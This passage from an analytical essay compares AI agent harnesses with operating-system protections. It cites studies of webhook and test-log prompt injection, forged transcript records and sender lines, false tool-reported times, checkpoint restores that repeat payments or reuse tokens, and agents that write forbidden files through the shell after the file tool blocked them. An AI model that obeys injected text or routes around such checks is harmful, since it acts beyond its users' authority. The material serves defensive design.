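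*When Consent Outlives Context* shows that stored approvals can outlast a session and apply to later work, but it doesn't test these alternatives. Its experiments measure history in completed tasks, not in hours asleep or changes of job, and they don't compare a user's prompt with a webhook, a timer or a restart. *Ring-0 by Default* examines what a resumed session restores, but not how approvals build up over time. Santos-Grueiro changed people's authority while an approval was waiting, but did not first give the agent a long history of permanent approvals.

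An experiment closer to Ana's week would combine these designs. Agents would first complete zero to 64 ordinary tasks, and real users would decide which approvals to make permanent. The researchers would then stop each session and change either nothing or one thing, such as a script, the user's rights or the task's status. They would wake matching copies of the session with a user's prompt, a genuine webhook, a webhook containing hostile text, a timer or a restart. Each copy would follow one of the three views, and all would have the same model and remaining work.

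As in Santos-Grueiro's tests, the researchers would use the services' own logs to check whether each action was authorised when it took effect. They would also need to count how many tasks were completed and how many requests came when nobody was there to answer.

The results could help decide between the views. If unauthorised actions were rare whenever nothing had changed, even in sessions with a long history, the pause alone would be no reason to drop narrow approvals. If they became common only after a change in the files or the user's rights, rechecking the files and rights would help more than asking for approval of every action. If hostile webhooks caused harm even when every approval was current, the harness would also need the limits that come with the event.

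## Where the comparison with operating systems fails

All three views borrow from operating systems. Keeping Monday's authority resembles a context switch, letting the event determine the authority resembles an interrupt, and checking the authority again follows complete mediation. But each mechanism is safe only because of something else in the machine, such as memory that programs can't write to or a handler whose code never changes, and agents lack many of those supports.

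### How much carries over

The broadest comparison is in *Ring-0 by Default*, which also contains the resume tests on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The researchers took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks, looked for each one's counterpart in current agents, and gave it a verdict:

| Verdict | Meaning | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | It works in essentially the same way, so existing defences carry over | 11 | Reading a file |
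| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | 26 | A limit on folders that applies to the file tool but not to shell commands |
| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | 65 | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | It exists but behaves differently, so the usual reasoning fails | 14 | Resuming a session |

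Nine of the 116 are also labeled "novel" because they involve a problem that operating systems never had. One such problem is the supply of tokens, the units of text a model processes, which use computation and cost money.

Only four of the 11 mechanisms that carry over intact are protections: hooks, separate address spaces, virtual machines and sandboxes. All four work at the border between the agent and its host machine, and none separates one part of a session from another.

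The figure of 65 is a rough measure. It counts a debugger and a privilege ring equally, and 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design. The experiments changed two verdicts, both from missing to degraded. If the untested verdicts changed at the same rate (two in 25), at least half of the mechanisms would still be missing.

Interrupts are one of the three groups of mechanisms that matter most for a resumed session, and one of the seven interrupt mechanisms carries over to agents. Hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at set points, such as before a tool call, work much like a processor's table of handlers. But when a user interrupts an agent, the model handles the consequences, and text in its input may lead it to ignore the interruption. There is also no guarantee that an interrupted action can safely start again.

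None of the eight identity mechanisms carries over intact. The agent has no identity apart from its user's and no lower privilege level for untrusted input, and it writes the record of its own actions. Among the lifecycle mechanisms, starting up carries over in form, although the agent can edit some of the files that load at every start. Resuming carries over in altered form because it restores the text of a session rather than a running state.

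Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user, the harness as the kernel, and the conversation as memory, whereas *Ring-0 by Default* treats the model and its conversation as the processor. The choice affects design because a kernel has to trust its processor but is designed for users who may try anything. Pirch and colleagues therefore make the safer assumption that an attacker may control everything the model produces, and they want the harness's rules to hold even then.

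The model is still an odd kind of user because it may carry out a stranger's request that it finds in a test log, whereas a developer would normally keep working for their employer. Pirch and colleagues compare this to a user who falls for phishing. The gateway, which receives messages, webhooks and timers, is the only major component in their architecture without a direct counterpart in an operating system. Events that wake an agent enter through the gateway.

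### An event's text outlasts the event

When an interrupt handler returns, the program's registers hold the same values as before, and the program continues as if nothing had happened. An agent does not resume unchanged, because the harness adds the event to the conversation and the model receives that text again with every later request.

In the generic agent loop that Pirch and colleagues describe, the harness uses the incoming event as the user prompt and builds the system prompt partly from the session's earlier context. Text that arrived in the user prompt with one event could therefore reappear in the system prompt at the next event, where it would have a higher instruction level.

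*Ring-0 by Default* tested how long outside text stays in an agent's session transcript. In all 15 runs, the content of a page fetched through the shell was still there after the agent finished its task. Deleting a file of notes did not remove the copy in the transcript. The tests didn't measure whether the remaining text changes what the model does later.

An interrupt handler deals with its event once, while an agent may process the same text hundreds of times, and this repetition alone may add some risk. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of following the stranger's request each time it receives the conversation. If the chances were independent, the model would have a 26% chance of following the request at least once after receiving the conversation 300 times. The real figure would be lower, because a model that ignores a sentence once will probably ignore it again.

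The lingering text is a problem for the view that the event should set the agent's authority. The rights in the employer's entry end with the turn, but the text stays in the conversation. If a maintainer approves the release on Friday and the same session publishes it, the session will have both the release token and the stranger's request to skip the check. Each event had suitable rights when it arrived, but no entry was written for the combination. Ding and colleagues describe the same danger for stored memories, which an attacker can plant in an ordinary interaction and which may take effect long after that session ends.

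Reading the log in a separate session is the closest equivalent to a return from an interrupt, but it also keeps anything useful in the log out of the main session.

### Instructions and data share a channel

Processors can mark parts of memory as data and prevent anything stored there from running as code. Pirch and colleagues compare defences against hostile instructions in text to this protection, but conclude that current models can't reliably separate instructions from data. A label such as "untrusted" is only more text in the same input.

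Ordinary programs are also isolated from one another. If a user chains three programs in a shell, each has its own memory and passes on only its output. In an agent, the results of all its tools accumulate in one conversation, where one tool's output can influence how the model uses the next tool. Pirch and colleagues found this in all four agents they studied. They suggest giving each tool call its own limited context, with explicit inputs and outputs, but none of the four agents does so.

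Even the sender of a message can be uncertain. A kernel can identify which process sent a signal, but a harness usually identifies a message's sender to the model by adding a line of text. In *Ring-0 by Default*, a sub-agent put a false sender line in its report to the main agent. Claude Code rewrote the line and Gemini CLI put the whole report in quotation marks, but in Codex the false line looked exactly like a real one. The researchers examined only the label, not whether it deceived the model.

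The error reports an agent receives have the same weakness. A kernel reports a failure as a number from a fixed list, while an agent receives a description in words and has to work out the cause. Anyone who can write part of that description can influence the agent's next step. The webhook that wakes Ana's agent is such a description, and the stranger wrote part of it.

### Saved conversations load unchecked

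A kernel can trust a program's saved identity because the program can't write to the memory that holds it. *Ring-0 by Default* tested whether agents protect their saved sessions by adding a false record to each agent's transcript and resuming the session. All three harnesses passed the record to the model as a user message, in 24 of 24 runs. They ignored a record in the wrong format in 18 of 18 runs, so they check a record's format but not its origin.

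The researchers don't regard this as an exploit, because an attacker would need write access to the user's files. But the agent often has that access. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt only because it filters a type of shell command, and it doesn't protect the file itself.

In principle, a request in a test log could therefore lead an agent to copy that request into its own transcript. After the next resume, the model would receive it as if Ana had typed it. These harnesses take each message's role from the file, whereas Linux never takes a program's privilege level from a signal frame.

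A harness could sign every record with a key that the agent can't read, or keep the log on another machine. The key is hard to hide if the harness and the agent's tools run under the same user account, as they do by default on a developer's computer. Signatures also leave two problems unsolved. The log containing the stranger's request would have a valid signature because it is a genuine record. Monday's transcript would also have a valid signature, so someone could restore that copy and erase whatever Ana told the agent on Wednesday.

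### Summaries can drop limits

When a harness runs short of space, it replaces part of the conversation with a summary, and the model may never receive the original wording again. A kernel that runs short of memory can avoid this loss by moving a page to disk and later restoring it exactly.

*Ring-0 by Default* cites earlier work in which standing constraints disappeared when a harness summarized a conversation, but doesn't test this itself. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the exact identifier or date that a later action needs and still score well on general tests of recall. According to Pirch and colleagues, a summary can also preserve errors or injected text, which then influence the agent's behaviour. These papers warn of such harm without measuring it, so how often summaries cause it remains unclear.

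Suppose Ana had told the agent on Monday to release the library once the tests passed, but only after a colleague had checked the licence. The summary "upgrade the library and release when tests pass" would be accurate but would leave out the licence check, giving the agent more freedom than Ana had given it. A summary can also omit where a statement came from. If it included "one check can be skipped" without attributing this to the stranger, the stranger's request would look like one of the agent's own notes. Ding and colleagues propose that when a system processes stored state, it should never widen the state's scope and should always preserve the record of where the state came from.

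Storing limits outside the conversation, as rules in the harness, would prevent a summary from removing them. But somebody would first have to turn Ana's sentence about the licence check into a rule, and people often state limits in passing.

### Time can come from a tool

An ordinary program can read the operating system's clock but can't set it. An agent learns the date from text, either in its prompt or in a tool's output. This matters more after a long pause, because the conversation alone doesn't show whether an hour or a week has passed. The agent may need the date to decide whether a credential has expired or a ban on releases has ended.

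*Ring-0 by Default* tested two ways to mislead an agent about time. In 30 runs, a note contained a false date that was relevant to renewing a certificate or to a ban on changes. No agent acted on it, because the model checked the computer's clock. In 15 other runs, a tool returned a false time, and the agents accepted it every time. In 15 comparison runs, the tool returned the true time and the agents always got the date right, which confirms that they relied on the tool.

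A stray date in a document is therefore unlikely to fool an agent that can check the clock, at least if the agent runs on the one model tested. An agent without access to the command line may have no second source for the date. The tests don't show how an agent would treat a date in a webhook, which is partly a message and partly data from a service.

Stored text also contains words whose meaning depends on when the model processes them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents restored from saved copies of their state in *Safe to Resume?* and counted 1,357 references in those copies that depended on outside context, including 222 uses of "now". A note to "publish the current version now" could refer to different code on Thursday than it did on Monday. Wu and colleagues recommend recording exact times and versions.

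This failure is the easiest to repair. The harness can read the clock, include the length of the pause in the model's input, and check whether a credential has expired without relying on the model.

### Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo outside effects

A kernel saves a program at the exact point where it stops. An agent framework saves checkpoints, which are copies of a session's state from particular moments. After a crash, the framework usually resumes from the latest checkpoint, which may be older than the agent's last action. Users can also go back to an earlier checkpoint. In either case, any emails and payments sent after that checkpoint remain sent, although the agent has no record of them.

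*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends Bob $500 and then asks a service Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the session to a point just before the transfer, and the agent pays Bob again. In tests with simulated services, the agent repeated its action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

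An operating system, like an agent's harness, can't recall a message that has left the machine. The usual remedy is to give each request a unique reference so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. This works if the restarted program sends the same reference. A model writes the request again and may invent a new reference, in which case a bank, for example, would treat it as a second transfer. The harness could solve this part of the problem by creating the reference itself and saving it before the first attempt.

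Used approvals can come back in the same way. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use token to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the session to the moment before it and tells the agent to delete another customer's data. The restored agent has the token and no record of using it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, both attempts at reuse succeeded when the service checked only the token's signature, and failed when the service kept its own list of used tokens. The experiment was small, but the result follows from how the service works, since a session restored to an earlier point can't contain evidence of what happened later.

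Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible action and, after a restore, having a second model compare new requests with the log. A repeated request would return the recorded result, and a different one would need an explicit decision to start a new branch of work. They have not yet built or tested this system, and the second model could misjudge a request.

Changing whether the agent acts or saves a checkpoint first doesn't prevent recovery errors. Wu and colleagues took 96 workflows that involved payments, messages or changes to resources, and caused a failure between the action and the checkpoint. Recovery repeated the action in 90 workflows when the agent acted first, and skipped it in 93 when the agent saved first.

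Wu and colleagues also restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs across five frameworks. In 67% of the runs, something the checkpoint didn't cover, such as the project's files, no longer matched it. In 68%, the agent did something different the second time. In 11%, the outside world had changed in a way that mattered. They counted any difference that could affect the outcome of the task, and a real recovery would normally use the latest checkpoint rather than a random one, so these figures are not rates of security failure.

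One framework, E2B, saves the entire sandbox, including its memory and running programs. It had no mismatches between the parts of its state, but it couldn't restore anything outside the sandbox.

### Rights that no local kernel governs

On a single computer, the kernel records who owns each program and file, and every request passes through it. Ana's rights are spread across a staff directory, a code host and a package registry. These systems don't control one another, and the harness on her machine doesn't control any of them.

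An agent's earlier choices can also depend on state in those services. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with Cline and a test mail service that applied each command to whichever mailbox was active:

1. The agent had permission to create a forwarding rule for a disposable test mailbox. It selected that mailbox, and Cline saved a checkpoint.
2. The agent created the rule, then selected the user's real mailbox for a check that changed nothing.
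3. A hostile tool caused an error, and the user restored the checkpoint.
4. The agent created the rule again. Its restored notes named the test mailbox, but the real one was still active, so the service began forwarding real mail.

The problem arose without anyone forging an approval or tampering with the checkpoint. An open file on Linux avoids this problem because its descriptor refers to the same file for as long as the program keeps the descriptor open. A mail service could provide much the same protection by requiring every command to name its mailbox.

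A local kernel doesn't fully protect credentials either, because it mainly separates users from one another, and an agent's tools normally run as the same user. *Ring-0 by Default* found that under all three harnesses a process could read secrets in another process's environment variables. When asked to read such a secret, a real model revealed the value in nine of 15 runs. In Gemini CLI the model masked the value every time, but no rule in the harness required this.

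### Anderson's three criteria

Defenders of the comparison can reply that many of these failures come from giving the model the kernel's job. If the harness controls what is allowed and the model can only request actions, hostile text can stay in the conversation without gaining permissions. *Ring-0 by Default* and Pirch and colleagues both recommend this arrangement.

James Anderson provided a way to test it in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. He described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access by a program to a resource. It has to meet three criteria:

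- Programs can't bypass it.
- The programs it controls can't tamper with it.
- It is small and simple enough for people to verify that it works.

*Ring-0 by Default* applies these criteria to common defences for agents. Rules in the prompt fail all three, because the model may ignore them, other text can override them, and nobody can prove what effect they will have. Hooks and limits on tools meet the first two and partly meet the third. A sandbox around the whole agent meets all three. These grades describe how each defence should work, but the same researchers' experiments show that real products can fall short.

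Checks were often easy to bypass. Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the project folder even in bypass mode, but its shell tool allows them. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the forbidden file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Codex's stricter modes avoid this because the operating system's sandbox covers whole processes rather than a single tool.

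In bypass mode, all three agents could also edit the settings files that control them, and Gemini CLI could do so in its edit-accepting mode too. The researchers didn't test whether the products then followed the changed settings. Still, a hook is only tamper-proof if the agent can't edit the file that registers it.

Reviewing models have a different weakness. The agent writes part of the text that a reviewer judges, and in Codex it can edit the file where the harness stores the verdict. When the researchers made the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex fail in five ways, such as by returning an empty answer, both systems blocked the action every time. But the researchers didn't try to talk a reviewer into approving a harmful action. Nobody can verify a neural network's judgement in Anderson's sense, whereas a few lines of code that look up Ana's rights in a staff directory are easy to inspect.

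*Resume Means Resume* (2026), which defines how systems should save and resume workflows, notes that a gate outside the agent's runtime covers every action because of its position. A check inside the code that saves and resumes sessions may miss some actions, so its developers have to measure how many actions it covers. For Ana's release, this favours the token-holding proxy described earlier over a check that runs only when the harness reloads her session.

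Running an agent in a container helps protect the machine from the agent, but it doesn't separate the users, skills and memories inside the agent. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four agents and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container, stopped four of the five attacks on the host's files, secrets and settings, as well as requests to arbitrary websites. But all five attacks on the separation between users, skills and memories still succeeded, including one in which a user extracted data from another user's session.

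### What remains when the harness decides

A well-designed harness can repair part of every failure, but only the clock comes close to a full repair:

| Failure | What the harness can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Event text that stays | Rights that end with the event | The text's influence on later work |
| One channel for all text | Checks that don't depend on the text | Bad choices within the agent's rights |
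| Unchecked saved sessions | Signed records that the agent can't alter | Hostile text in genuine records |
| Lossy summaries | Limits stored as rules | Limits that nobody turned into rules |
| Time from a tool | A trusted clock and date checks | Little, if every time limit uses that clock |
| Restored checkpoints | Fixed references and a log of outside actions | Services that can't recognise a repeated request |
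| Rights in outside services | A proxy that checks rights before each use | Other routes to the service, and changes the proxy hasn't received |

Bad choices within the agent's rights are the hardest to prevent. On Thursday, Ana's agent may push code to the upgrade branch because the task, her current rights and the event all allow it. A stranger who can't get the agent to release the library might still persuade it to weaken a test or add a harmful dependency. Every check would pass because the checks cover only the agent's permission to push code, not the quality of that code.

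Kernels don't judge what a program writes to its own files either. But an ordinary program resumes with the same code, so its developers can test in advance how it will use its access. What an agent does after it resumes depends partly on the event that resumed it. Narrow rights reduce the possible damage, and a maintainer who reviews the code before a release may catch the rest, if the agent can't skip that review.
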